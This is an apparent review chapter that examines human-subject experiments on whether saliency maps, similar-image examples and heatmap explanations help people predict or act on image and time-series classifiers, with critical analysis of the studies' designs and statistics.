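If people either know the answer or guess, a score of 40% with four options means they know the answer on 20% of trials (k = 0.2). With two options, the same k would give a score of 60%. One advantage of having more options is that lucky guesses add less noise. At k = 0.2, a two-option test needs 2.25 times as many trials as a four-option test to estimate k equally precisely.

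Offering more options can improve a test in some ways and worsen it in others. Jäkel, Hill and Wichmann (2004) measured how well three people could see faint contrasts when given two, four or eight alternatives. Four alternatives gave the best model fits, but two gave the least bias. Colin and colleagues used only two categories to limit their participants' mental effort.

For two of the methods, Kim and colleagues also asked which category the model had chosen, which does measure fidelity. One was Grad-CAM. The other was BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the image. The results for birds show how much the wording matters:

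| | Question | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Which is the true species? | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Grad-CAM | Which did the model choose? | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet | Which is the true species? | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| BagNet | Which did the model choose? | 50.4% | 30.0% |

When the model was wrong, people who saw Grad-CAM maps identified the true species about as often as they would by guessing, but they were correct twice as often when asked which species the model had chosen. BagNet's low scores are more surprising because BagNet always chooses the category with the most evidence, so participants only had to find the reddest map. Kim and colleagues infer that the maps for its top candidates look too much alike.

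Hiding the names prevents belief projection, since participants cannot pick "barn" from four unlabelled maps, but it also means that these scores cannot show whether an explanation overcomes projection. Colin and colleagues also object that Kim and colleagues simplified the more complex explanations to make the task manageable. For ProtoTree, a classifier that decides in up to ten steps, participants worked through only the last two. A method that is too complicated for people should arguably score lower.

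In another task, participants saw one explanation at a time and judged whether the model was right. With Grad-CAM explanations of bird classifications, they believed 72.4% of the model's right answers and 67.2% of its wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this trust to confirmation bias, but no group judged answers without explanations, so the explanations may not have caused it.

### What people choose when they miss

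On an error trial with two options, anyone who fails to predict the model's answer has chosen the true label. Four options leave room for other mistakes. *Keeping Parts Honest*, a 2026 pilot with 33 people, reused the four-option task to compare Grad-CAM with three classifiers that explain their decisions through parts of the bird. From its published percentages, one can work out what people chose on the trials where the model was wrong:

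| | True species | Model's answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 16 | 14 | 20 |
| ProtoViT | 12 | 19 | 18 |
| PDiscoFormer | 10 | 18 | 21 |
| IsoPartFormer | 15 | 23 | 12 |

With IsoPartFormer, the pilot's new method, people chose the model's wrong answer on 23 of 50 trials, nearly twice the rate expected by chance. This is a success as a prediction of the model, though it would be a failure if the task were to identify the bird.

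Participants in the pilot were asked only for the true species. Their choices were then also scored against the model's answer, and the result was reported as "simulatability". Changing the scoring alone reverses the order of Grad-CAM and ProtoViT. Grad-CAM is ahead on the true species (40.4% against 39.4%) but behind on the model's answer (38.4% against 46.5%). Neither difference is strong evidence with only 99 trials per method. More importantly, participants were told that the model's answer might be wrong. Some may have recognised that answer and deliberately chosen another species, so their choices are a poor measure of what they would have predicted if asked for the model's answer.

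A test's difficulty depends on which wrong options it offers as well as how many. Kim and colleagues used the model's own top candidates. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, offered five labels, four of them picked at random from ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They told participants the true label and that the classifier had got it wrong, then asked which wrong label it had given. Without any maps, people were right 81% of the time in one experiment and 73% in another, compared with the 20% expected by chance. They probably often chose the label that best suited the picture.

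Saliency maps lowered those scores to 73% and 63%. The second experiment provides stronger evidence because it used the same 200 photographs in both conditions, with different workers in each. In that experiment, the maps significantly lowered accuracy for two kinds of error, from 84% to 66% for confusions between things that look alike and from 59% to 41% for labels suggested by the setting, such as "shower curtain" for a bathroom without one. Participants already knew that the classifier was wrong, so the maps could help only by showing which mistake it had made, not by making people more suspicious. The maps evidently didn't show this, although a single good map might have worked better than the five each participant saw at once.

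### "Which label?" and "Will it be right?"

*Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) describes its task as predicting whether a classifier would label an image correctly. The classifier sorted photographs into "baseball" and "not baseball". On each trial, the 149 participants gave their own answer, predicted the classifier's, and then found out what it was.

When there are two categories and a participant knows the true one, asking whether the classifier will be right is the same as asking which label it will give. The questions differ when a participant makes the same mistake as the classifier and trusts the classifier's answer. That participant would predict the label correctly but wrongly say that the classifier will be right. With many categories, though, the correctness question is easier in one respect, because participants can predict that the classifier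 will be wrong without having to predict which wrong label it will give.

All participants worked through three blocks of 20 photographs. In the last two blocks, one group also saw the four images that the classifier's network represented as most similar to each photograph. These neighbours often belonged to the other category, which could warn people of a mistake. In the first block, the control group scored 12.0 on average and the group that would later see neighbours scored 12.3. In the last block, the averages were 12.8 and 14.3, a clear difference (p < .0001).

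But the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photographs in each block, and people in the control group recognised the true category about 98% of the time. People could therefore have scored close to 14 by giving their own answer every time. Those shown the neighbours beat that strategy by only about 0.3 of a photograph. They also did better when more of the neighbours matched the classifier's answer, so some may have chosen the majority category, which requires little understanding of the classifier.

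People who saw neighbours also became worse at recognising baseball themselves, with their own answers falling from 98.9% correct to 92.4% and 93.4%. Glasgow and colleagues call this "mechanomorphizing", the reverse of treating a machine as human. In the last block, these people made about one extra mistake each. If each of those mistakes matched one of the classifier's, they could account for roughly 0.9 of the 1.5-photograph advantage over the control group. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from people starting to classify the photographs as the classifier did, rather than keeping its answers separate from their own.

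Other evidence suggests that similar images are at least as useful as maps. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) compared the two in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, where people classified photographs with an AI's help. Maps were no more effective than the most similar training images, and on dog breeds, people using maps with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone.

### Ratings, user tasks and computed scores

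Researchers could skip these experiments if ratings or computed scores identified the same methods as best. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared all three kinds of evaluation and found that they gave different results. The 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, each worked with Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method whose maps look like outlines. For each of 12 ImageNet categories, they studied three photographs with maps, estimated the classifier's accuracy on that category, and predicted which of six more photographs it would label correctly.

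| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and trust | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best on computed measures (of 7) | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME and Guided Backpropagation for estimating accuracy, but significantly better only than LIME for predicting individual answers. The advantage was small, and the presentation may have contributed to it. Participants saw Grad-CAM's colours on top of a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's background was faint and Guided Backpropagation had no background.

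It is also unclear whether any of the maps helped, because every group saw some kind of map. Kares and colleagues describe error rates of 37–40% as slightly better than chance. But ResNet-50, the network they used, labels about three quarters of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, so if their sample was typical, a participant who always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time.

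The computed measures did not agree with one another. Of the three that measured explanation correctness, one favoured Grad-CAM and two favoured Guided Backpropagation. Kares and colleagues also checked whether better values on each measure went with better estimates of the classifier's accuracy. They found 12 significant associations, but in seven of them better values went with worse estimates. The most promising measure was the share of a map that falls on the labelled object, which went with better estimates for two of the three methods. Kim and colleagues had found almost no link between similar measures and people's judgements.

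Those associations are less certain than their p-values indicate, because the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between categories, of which there were only 12. If the classifier's accuracy on ostriches happened to be easy to guess, any unusual property of the ostrich maps would seem to help.

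## Time series: people who predict correctly and name the wrong rule

Colin and colleagues found no clear link between a saliency map's correctness and its usefulness, but the six kinds of map they compared also differed in other ways. Baer and colleagues varied only correctness, using artificial explanations with a known amount of error. In their study, 200 people used these explanations to predict an AI's answers, then described the pattern they thought the AI used. Among people shown fully correct explanations, about half of the best predictors named a wrong pattern or none.

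### Curves that mean nothing to anyone

The inputs were time series, which are sequences of values over time, drawn as curves of 200 points. Software generated each curve as a random walk, a line that takes a small random step up or down at every point, then added a single peak or valley covering 30 points at a random place. Only this addition determined the class, with a peak for Class A and a valley for Class B.

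The added peak has a height of 1, and a random walk with these steps typically drifts by about 0.8 over 30 points. Most curves therefore have several natural peaks and valleys that look much like the added one. To find the added peak, participants needed the explanation, a heatmap over the curve marking the points that had supposedly mattered most to the AI.

Participants could not score well through belief projection or knowledge of the subject, because nobody has an opinion about whether an unlabelled curve belongs to Class A or Class B. With a photograph of a barn, they would already have an opinion about what it shows.

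The heatmap did not reveal the answer either. The software placed peaks and valleys without regard to class, so the heatmap alone showed participants where to look but not what was there. They had to examine the highlighted part of the curve and interpret it themselves. By the test that Hase, Zhang and colleagues used for leakage, these explanations do not leak, even though they stayed on the screen throughout.

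Baer and colleagues classified each curve by a known rule and presented the class as an AI's answer. They did not use a real classifier because they could not have known exactly what drove its answers or how correct an explanation was. Knowing the rule let them shift the highlight sideways by a set amount, so that it overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. The highlight otherwise looked the same.

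All participants had at least a bachelor's degree. They predicted the AI's answers for 20 training curves, with feedback after each, and then for 20 test curves without feedback. Half of the curves in each phase belonged to Class A, so a participant who guessed or always answered "A" would score about 50%. Even someone who knew the rule might not reach 100%, because the random walk sometimes hides the added peak.

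### How accuracy fell as the heatmaps got worse

| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Baer and colleagues planned five comparisons in advance and ran two tests on each. They used one to check whether accuracy fell at all and the other to check whether they could rule out a fall of 10 points or more (at least two extra errors in 20 trials).

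| Comparison | Fall in accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | 6.6 | −1.7 to 14.8 | Inconclusive |
| 100% to 70% | 14.6 | 7.0 to 22.2 | Meaningful fall |
| 100% to 55% | 16.5 | 9.0 to 24.0 | Meaningful fall |
| 85% to 70% | 8.1 | 1.9 to 14.2 | Meaningful fall |
| 70% to 55% | 1.9 | −3.2 to 7.0 | No meaningful difference |

The three meaningful falls would remain significant after a correction for five comparisons, which the analysis did not include.

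Baer and colleagues interpret the results as a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors in the heatmap make no difference. A steady decline that stops at chance fits the averages about as well. People's accuracy fell about as much between 100% and 85% as between 85% and 70%, where it was only 4.4 points above chance. The study could rule out a further fall of 10 points, but this is not surprising because such a fall would have taken accuracy to about 44%, well below chance.

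Heatmaps with 55% overlap were nearly useless, perhaps because they highlighted mostly one side of a peak or valley. If the top of a peak is in the middle of its 30 points, a highlight with 55% overlap has moved far enough to put the top almost at the highlight's edge. Most of what remains highlighted looks like a slope. Because the highlight moved left or right at random, a peak would produce a rising slope about as often as a falling one, and so would a valley. Participants who studied that slope would learn nothing about the class. Since every group had heatmaps, the experiment cannot show whether the poor ones misled people or simply failed to help.

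An earlier study, *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), also varied the accuracy of explanations, for a system that answered queries about activities in videos. It found no significant difference in how well people predicted the system's answers with accurate explanations, inaccurate ones or none. People can probably answer many such queries themselves, so an explanation can add less.

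### Two clusters of participants

Few of the participants shown fully correct heatmaps scored near their group's average of .690. Of the 51 participants, 23 predicted at least 80% of the answers, while many others were close to 50%. If the remaining 28 averaged exactly 50%, the top 23 averaged about 92%.

With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. The standard deviations in those groups, .131 and .125, are only slightly larger than the .112 that random guessing would produce over 20 trials. Worse heatmaps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone a little less accurate. In training, only the group with fully correct heatmaps rose clearly above chance, by the seventh curve.

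It is unclear why so many people failed with perfect heatmaps. Some may not have known how to use them. Across the four groups, 23 people (not the same 23 as above) described only the heatmap when asked for the AI's pattern, writing for instance that it "focused on the hot areas". Better presentation might help such people. *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach* (2024), a study of 69 people, found that explanations redesigned to suit different problem-solving styles led to significantly better mental models. Some participants may also not have tried hard, since they worked online and their median completion time was just over 12 minutes.

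### Half of the best predictors did not name the rule

After the test, participants described in their own words how the AI told the classes apart. Two coders counted an answer as right if it mentioned local peaks or valleys, and as wrong if it named something else, such as the curve's overall trend or the position of the highlight. "None" covers people who reported no pattern or described only the heatmap. The table shows the group with fully correct heatmaps.

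| Accuracy on test curves | Right rule | Wrong rule | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 12 | 9 | 2 | 23 |
| Below 80% | 2 | 22 | 4 | 28 |

Luck cannot explain the 23 high scores in the top row. Someone tossing a coin has about a 0.6% chance of predicting at least 16 of 20 answers, so even one score that high would be unlikely among 51 people tossing coins. The 11 good predictors who failed to name the rule must have learned something that helped them predict. Because only 23 people predicted this well, the 95% confidence interval for the share of them who named the right rule is wide, from about 31% to 73%.

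People who predicted well were more likely to name the right rule. About half of them did, compared with 7% of the others. The connection was weaker with 85% overlap, where 17 people named the right rule but only 8 of them reached 80% accuracy.

*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) found a similar gap among 1,250 participants. People whose mental model completely matched the algorithm's objective predicted its behaviour with 97.5% accuracy. However, only 133 people had a high or complete match, while about 100 others (8% of participants) reached 80% accuracy with little or no match. Even if all 133 also reached 80%, more than two fifths of the accurate predictors were largely wrong about the algorithm's objective.

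### Why might good predictors describe the wrong rule?

The coders may have misjudged some answers. They initially agreed on 173 of the 200 and settled the other 27 by discussion. If all 23 good predictors had named the right rule, and the coders misread answers as often as they first disagreed, they would have marked only about three of the 23 as wrong. The true error rate could be higher, because both coders can make the same mistake on an ambiguous answer such as "it goes up in the red part", which could refer to a peak or a trend.

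Coding errors could also overstate people's knowledge. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that a brief mention of "peaks" could count as right even if the person did not fully understand the rule. Someone who looks for peaks anywhere on the curve will predict badly, which may be why 9 of the 17 people who named the rule with 85% overlap scored below 80%. Coding errors probably account for only part of the gap.

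People may instead have known the rule but been unable to put it into words. Psychologists have long studied this with artificial grammars, in which people see strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey, reports that people do this well above chance without being able to state the rules. In one experiment, people who said they were literally guessing still classified 65% of strings correctly.

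Of the 11 participants who predicted well but failed to name the rule, nine named a wrong pattern. People who knew the rule but couldn't put it into words would more likely have said they had no idea, although anyone asked for a pattern may feel obliged to offer one. Some participants may still have had this unspoken knowledge, because the shape of a curve is hard to describe.

Psychologists disagree about how far to trust such reports. *Implicit learning of unfamiliar tone sandhi patterns in lexical recognition* notes that people may leave out knowledge they are unsure of or forget it before they are asked. But in *Data-driven sequence learning or search*, free descriptions were better than prompted recall at identifying who had discovered a hidden sequence. People who could describe the sequence had suddenly become faster at the task, even if they did poorly on the recall test. Researchers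 could make a similar check for the curves by looking for a sudden jump in each person's accuracy during training. Confidence ratings after every prediction would also help, because people who know what they are doing should be more confident when they are right.

People may also have learned to use the heatmap without forming a picture of the AI. Baer and colleagues report that Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) distinguished between a person's mental models of the domain, the AI and the explanation. For the barn photograph, these would be knowing what barns look like, that a weathervane can mislead the classifier, and that red areas on the map are important. A high score can reflect any of the three. Domain knowledge was no help with the curves, but accuracy still depended on both of the other models. A participant might learn to answer "A" whenever there is a bump under the highlight and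 consider this a trick for the task rather than the way the AI decides.

Researchers usually separate these two kinds of knowledge by hiding the explanation during the test, as Hase and Bansal did. That would not work with these curves, because without the heatmap even a person who knows the rule cannot tell which peak determines the AI's answer. A flat line with a single peak would be a better test. Anyone who understands the rule should predict "A" without a heatmap, while someone who has learned only to look under the highlight would have to guess. A person who predicts correctly has in effect learned the AI's rule, even if they call it a trick.

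### Wrong rules that usually work

A person can also predict well with a wrong rule that usually gives the same answer as the right one. Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues (2024), in *XAI for Time Series Classification*, suggest this as one explanation for an odd result with real classifiers. Their 65 participants, who were students and researchers in informatics, studied typical curves from two classes, then predicted a classifier's answers for ten new curves from each of up to three datasets.

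Giving people more information did not improve their predictions. People who saw only the typical curves were 70.2% accurate. A second group, who also saw altered versions that changed the classifier's answer, were 65.9% accurate. A third group, who could edit the curves and watch the classifier's answer and confidence change, were 64.0% accurate.

Håvardstun and colleagues suggest that a rule of thumb drawn from typical curves might work for, say, 80% of test curves. Someone who experiments may find the exceptions, drop the rule and predict worse. If so, people with a more accurate picture of the classifier would get lower scores. The evidence is weak, since each group had only 16 to 24 people per dataset and the differences could be due to chance. People who could edit the curves also spent no more time on the task than the others, so they may not have explored much.

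People did best on a dataset of pedestrian counts at a street corner in Melbourne, where the classifier separated weekdays from weekends. They correctly predicted 79.0% of its answers, compared with 62.7% for household power demand and 58.4% for car charging. The rule they mentioned most was that a sharp dip at the start of the curve meant one class. The classifier may use this dip, or the dip may only correlate with its answers. The classifier was right on 96% of this dataset, so people may also have predicted its answers from what they already knew about how busy streets are on different days.

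With the artificial curves, an almost correct rule could have worked even better. A participant who answered "A" whenever the highlighted part of the curve was higher than the parts on either side would nearly always have matched the AI's answers, but might have described the rule as one about height and never mentioned peaks. Some of the nine wrong descriptions may have been of this kind, and others may have come from people who could not describe what they had learned.

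Baer and colleagues accept that one open question cannot separate these possibilities, and suggest interviews or asking people to think aloud as they predict. *How to Answer Why* (2020) proposes comparing a user's mental model with the system's actual workings before and after an explanation. The artificial curves suit this comparison because their rule is known. Researchers could ask people to choose between several candidate rules, then ask them to predict the classifications of curves for which those rules give different answers.

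### Understanding as several abilities

Whether the 11 good predictors understood the AI depends on what counts as understanding. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose defining it by what a person can do, and describe six groups of abilities. The table shows how these apply to the curves.

| Ability | Example with the curves |
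|---|---|
| Recognizing | Knowing that the heatmap marks important points |
| Assessing | Noticing that an answer is unreasonable |
| Predicting | Saying which class the AI will choose |
| Intervening | Changing a curve so that the AI changes its answer |
| Explaining | Saying that a local peak or valley decides the class |
| Designing | Specifying a system that would decide in the same way |

Abilities lower in the table tend to be more demanding, although Speith and colleagues put intervening and explaining on the same level. They note that people can learn to predict a system just by watching its inputs and outputs, without knowing how it works. On this account, someone could predict the AI's answers without being able to explain them.

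The reverse also happened. Two people with fully correct heatmaps named the rule but predicted less than 80% of the answers. Similarly, the word list in Arora and colleagues' study helped people change a classifier's answers but not predict them.

One objection is that people can appear to have an ability without understanding anything, by repeating an explanation they do not grasp or guessing correctly when a system has few possible answers. Speith and colleagues reply that neither counts as explaining or predicting. They recommend asking people to rephrase explanations and to make predictions for a range of altered cases. Luck is unlikely to explain a score of 80% on 20 trials, but the trials cannot rule out a shortcut that works on all 20.

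*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) takes the stricter view that being able to replicate a process does not necessarily mean understanding it. It distinguishes declarative knowledge (knowing that something is so) from procedural knowledge (knowing how to do something). The good predictors who named the wrong rule clearly had some procedural knowledge.

At the other extreme, *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) builds on the abilities account to define understanding as having "one or several" of the relevant abilities. By this definition, all 11 good predictors understood the AI, and so did anyone who could name its rule but not use it. The definition is too broad to help much in judging an explanation.

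Whether a person needs to predict a system's output or know what it responds to depends on the task. Speith and colleagues give the example of April, who applies for a job at a company that uses AI to rank applicants. A careers consultant who can predict that the system will rank April highly knows enough to advise her to apply. If the system rejects her and she suspects discrimination, she needs to know what led to the rejection. Someone who predicts the system well but is wrong about what it responds to could give her a false reason.

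### Do people know whether they understand?

Participants also rated five statements about the explanations, including one that they understood how the AI worked. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed with that statement. With 70% and 55% overlap, 40% and 37% still agreed, although no one in those groups predicted more than 75% of the answers.

Across the four groups, the ratings correlated strongly with one another (.65 to .83) but only weakly with accuracy (at most .24). The correlation with accuracy was somewhat stronger in the group with fully correct heatmaps (.28 to .43) and mostly close to zero in the other groups.

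Some of these weak correlations were unavoidable. With 70% or 55% overlap, chance alone would produce roughly three quarters of the variation in people's scores, and people cannot know how lucky their guesses were. The group with 85% overlap provides better evidence because about two thirds of the variation in its scores appears to reflect real differences in ability. Most of the ratings in that group still had almost no relation to accuracy, which supports Speith and colleagues' view that researchers should not use self-reports to measure understanding.

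### An AI that is never wrong

The simulated AI always gave the curve's true class, so the trial mix p is 1 and specificity is undefined. Fidelity is also identical to first-order accuracy, so a participant who learned what separates Class A from Class B would score the same as one who learned how the AI decides. The experiment therefore cannot show whether correct explanations help people foresee the AI's mistakes, which was the main difficulty in the ImageNet experiment.

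Baer and colleagues propose a future study that separately varies whether the AI is correct and whether the explanation is correct. Suppose the true class depends on a peak or valley, but the AI has learned to use the curve's overall trend. A heatmap could accurately mark the trend as what the AI uses, or it could mislead people about the AI by marking the peak or valley that determines the true class. Such a study could test whether people notice that the AI is using the wrong feature.

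To notice that, participants would first have to learn the true classes. They could then classify each curve themselves and again predict the AI's classification by assuming it matches their own.

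## X-rays and meals: from predicting the AI to acting on its advice

Radiologists may assume that an AI will give the same diagnosis they would. To check for this, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, asked doctors to diagnose each chest X-ray themselves before predicting the AI's diagnosis. The AI was meant to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space around it.

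### Recording the doctor's own diagnosis first

The participants were seven radiology residents from London and New York and one medical student. They went through these steps for each of eight scans:

1. They rated the scan from 0 (certain that pneumothorax is absent) to 100 (certain that it is present).
2. They studied four other scans, which the researchers had chosen by Bayesian teaching. The AI had correctly found a pneumothorax in one, correctly ruled it out in another, raised a false alarm on a third and missed a pneumothorax in the fourth. Each came with the true diagnosis, the AI's answer and a saliency map.
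3. They saw the original scan again, now with the AI's saliency map.
4. They predicted the AI's diagnosis on a similar scale, with their own diagnosis still on the screen.
5. They found out whether the prediction was right.

On average, participants correctly predicted the AI's answer for 6 of the 8 scans, and nobody scored below 5. Someone guessing by coin toss has a 36% chance of getting at least 5 right, so one such score is weak evidence that a person can predict the AI. The chance that eight people guessing this way would all get at least 5 right is about 3 in 10,000.

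The AI was wrong on half of the scans, so a doctor who diagnosed every scan correctly and expected the AI to agree would score only 4. But these doctors made mistakes too. Their ratings averaged only 21 points higher for scans with a pneumothorax than for scans without one (95% interval 8 to 34). Making some of the same mistakes as the AI could have raised their scores, so a score of 6 doesn't rule out belief projection.

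The doctors' own ratings allow a better test. Folke and colleagues fitted a model of this form:

prediction = a + b × own diagnosis + c × AI's answer

The AI's answer is 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent", and a varies between participants. If doctors only projected their own diagnoses, c would be zero, because knowing the AI's actual answer would not help predict their ratings once their diagnoses were known. Including the AI's answer clearly improved the model's predictions of ratings left out of the fitting (by 11.8 on a logarithmic scale, standard error 3.5), so the doctors' predictions followed the AI beyond what their first opinions could explain. The ImageNet experiment could not show this because it did not record people's own answers.

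Another version of the model let the weight of the doctor's own diagnosis depend on the AI's answer. When the AI answered "absent", the doctors' diagnoses had no relation to their predictions (slope 0.00, 95% interval −0.22 to 0.22). When it answered "present", each additional point in their own rating went with a prediction 0.37 points higher (0.10 to 0.64). Doctors who were certain that a lung was healthy gave predictions about 12 points higher if the AI had found a pneumothorax, though the interval includes zero (−2 to 27). For a doctor whose own rating was 50, the model implies a difference of about 31 points.

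Folke and colleagues conclude that doctors used their own diagnosis as a starting point when the AI was right, but not when it was wrong. Their statistical model can't show this because it separates scans by the AI's answer, not by whether that answer was correct. Half of the AI's "present" answers were false alarms. Letting the slopes differ between the two answers also barely improved the model (0.5, standard error 2.3), so the difference may be noise.

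### Did the explanations help?

Nobody in the study predicted the AI's diagnoses without explanations, so we cannot tell how much the explanations contributed. Participants may also have learned from the feedback after each scan.

The saliency map helped them a great deal. The AI first gives every pixel a probability of pneumothorax, then answers "present" if enough pixels have a high enough probability. The map displays those same probabilities, so someone who learns that large bright patches mean "present" can read many of the answers off it. Hase and Bansal tried to prevent this leakage by hiding explanations during the test. A score of 6 out of 8 is not especially impressive with such a map on the screen.

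The map could also have changed the doctors' opinions. Suppose a doctor overlooks a small pneumothorax, sees it highlighted on the map and realises the mistake. The doctor may then predict "present" because that is now their diagnosis. In the regression, this would look like following the AI beyond the doctor's own opinion, although the doctor is still projecting. Researchers could detect this by asking for a second diagnosis after the explanation.

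With only 64 predictions, a few unusual scans could also have a large effect. The models allow for differences between participants but not between scans.

A larger X-ray study, *GANterfactual*, also had no group without explanations. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, each of its 118 non-experts received one of three kinds of explanation and predicted whether an AI would find pneumonia in 12 X-rays. People who saw counterfactual images, which are versions of an X-ray altered to change the AI's answer, predicted significantly better than people who saw either of two kinds of saliency map. The AI relied on how cloudy parts of the lung looked. The maps marked much the same places in healthy and infected lungs without showing how cloudy the AI took them to be, while the altered images made the difference visible. This supports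 Colin and colleagues' suggestion that saliency maps show where a model looks but not what it sees there.

### Two meanings of sensitivity

Doctors already use the word "sensitivity" for the share of people with a disease whom a test detects. In a prediction test, it means the share of the AI's correct answers that a participant predicts. The eight scans in the pneumothorax study fit into a table for each meaning. This one compares the AI's answers with the true diagnoses:

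| | Pneumothorax present | Pneumothorax absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers "present" | 2 (true positives) | 2 (false positives) | 4 |
| AI answers "absent" | 2 (false negatives) | 2 (true negatives) | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The AI's diagnostic sensitivity on this set is 2 / 4 = 50%, and its diagnostic specificity is also 50%. Both figures result from how the scans were chosen. On the full collection of X-rays, the AI was about 90% accurate.

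The other table is for a participant who predicts six of the AI's answers, here with an invented split:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant predicts the AI's answer | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Participant predicts the other answer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 8 |

This participant's sensitivity and specificity are both 3 / 4 = 75%. Someone who predicted all four of the AI's correct answers and two of its four errors would also score 6, but with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 50%. Folke and colleagues report only the total score, so their result could reflect either pattern.

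When the AI misses a pneumothorax, its diagnostic sensitivity falls. In the prediction test, the same X-ray counts towards the participant's specificity, because the AI got it wrong. A report that "sensitivity improved" could mean that the AI finds more disease, that doctors find more disease with its help, or that doctors predict more of its correct answers.

Specificity in a prediction test also combines AI errors with very different consequences. A doctor who foresees both missed cases but neither false alarm scores 50%, and so does a doctor who foresees only the two false alarms. Knowing when the AI will miss a collapsed lung is usually more valuable, since a false alarm may lead only to a second look. Medical studies would be more useful if they reported predictions separately for all four kinds of scan.

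### Certifying the AI

The doctors then saw 16 more scans with the AI's answer and decided whether they would certify the AI for similar images. They said they would for 46 of 64 correct answers (72%) and 25 of 64 wrong ones (39%). Folke and colleagues call this appropriate trust. Adding examples to the saliency map made no reliable difference.

The doctors seem to have mostly diagnosed the scan themselves and certified the AI's answer whenever it matched their own, which could produce this pattern even if they knew nothing about the AI. Six of the eight doctors had to state whether they agreed with the AI, and their certifications matched their agreement in 88 of 96 decisions. In 16 of the 25 cases where doctors certified a wrong answer, their reason was that they agreed with it.

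The exceptions are better evidence that doctors were thinking about how the AI works. Sometimes they accepted its answer but withheld certification because it had looked in the wrong place or done badly on a certain type of patient, such as those with previous lung surgery.

### Why predictions and decisions can come apart

Certification is closer than prediction to the way doctors would use such a system, because they see the AI's answer and decide what to do with it. But a doctor can be good at one task and bad at the other. Suppose a scan shows a collapsed lung that the AI misses, and the doctor does not change their diagnosis after seeing the AI's answer:

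| Doctor's own diagnosis | What the doctor expects from the AI | Prediction | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Absent | Right | Right |
| Present | Present | Wrong | Right |
| Absent | Absent | Right | Wrong |
| Absent | Present | Wrong | Wrong |

The doctor bases the prediction only on what they expect from the AI and the decision only on their own diagnosis, so an explanation could improve predictions without improving any decisions. What people know about the AI affects their decisions only when they are unsure and use that knowledge to judge whether to follow its advice.

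### The meals experiment

Buçinca and colleagues gave both tasks to lay people, using the same two kinds of explanation. Participants saw 24 pictures of meals. The question was whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time. For half of the meals, its explanation was four pictures of plates it rated as similar. For the other half, it was a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. On some trials where the AI answered incorrectly, the list was visibly wrong, for example with avocados and bacon in place of apples and beets.

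In the prediction task, 183 people learned each meal's true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with explanations, 19 saw the answers alone and 18 had no AI.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all meals | 64% | 64% |
| Correct predictions, AI wrong | 40% | 41% |
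| Correct decisions, AI right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions, AI wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trusted more, prediction task | 58% | 42% |
| Trusted more, decision task | 35% | 65% |

The prediction task showed no difference between the two kinds of explanation. In the decision task, people corrected significantly more of the AI's errors when it showed similar plates than when it listed ingredients (p = .01), though overall accuracy did not differ significantly. People trusted and preferred the AI that showed similar plates in the prediction task, but in the decision task they trusted and preferred the one that listed ingredients, even though they corrected fewer of its errors.

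Buçinca and colleagues conclude that prediction tasks may not predict the results of real decisions. Their evidence is strong for ratings, and they obtained the same main results when they repeated both experiments. Their evidence is weaker for performance. The prediction task missed a difference that appeared only when the AI was wrong, but it did not favour the wrong explanation. How much that difference matters depends on how often the AI is right. Participants shown similar plates scored 15 points higher when the AI was wrong and 3 points lower when it was right, so their advantage would disappear if the AI were right about 83% of the time.

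Buçinca and colleagues attribute the mismatch to attention, since people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer but can ignore it when making a decision. In the prediction task, participants found ingredient lists more mentally demanding, which may be why they preferred the plates. In a further study, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the plates, as people had in the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that thinking aloud made participants pay more attention to the explanations, but a result of eight out of 11 would also occur fairly often by chance.

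Another explanation is that the two tasks gave people different information. Participants who predicted the AI's answers already knew each meal's fat content. Those who made decisions did not, so seeing four similar plates labelled as high or low in fat also taught them a little about nutrition. That could improve their decisions without improving their understanding of the AI.

Knowing the fat content should also have made the prediction task fairly easy. Someone who ignored the explanations and always repeated the true answer would have scored 75%, well above the 64% that participants actually scored. Since nobody made predictions without explanations, the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped or distracted people.

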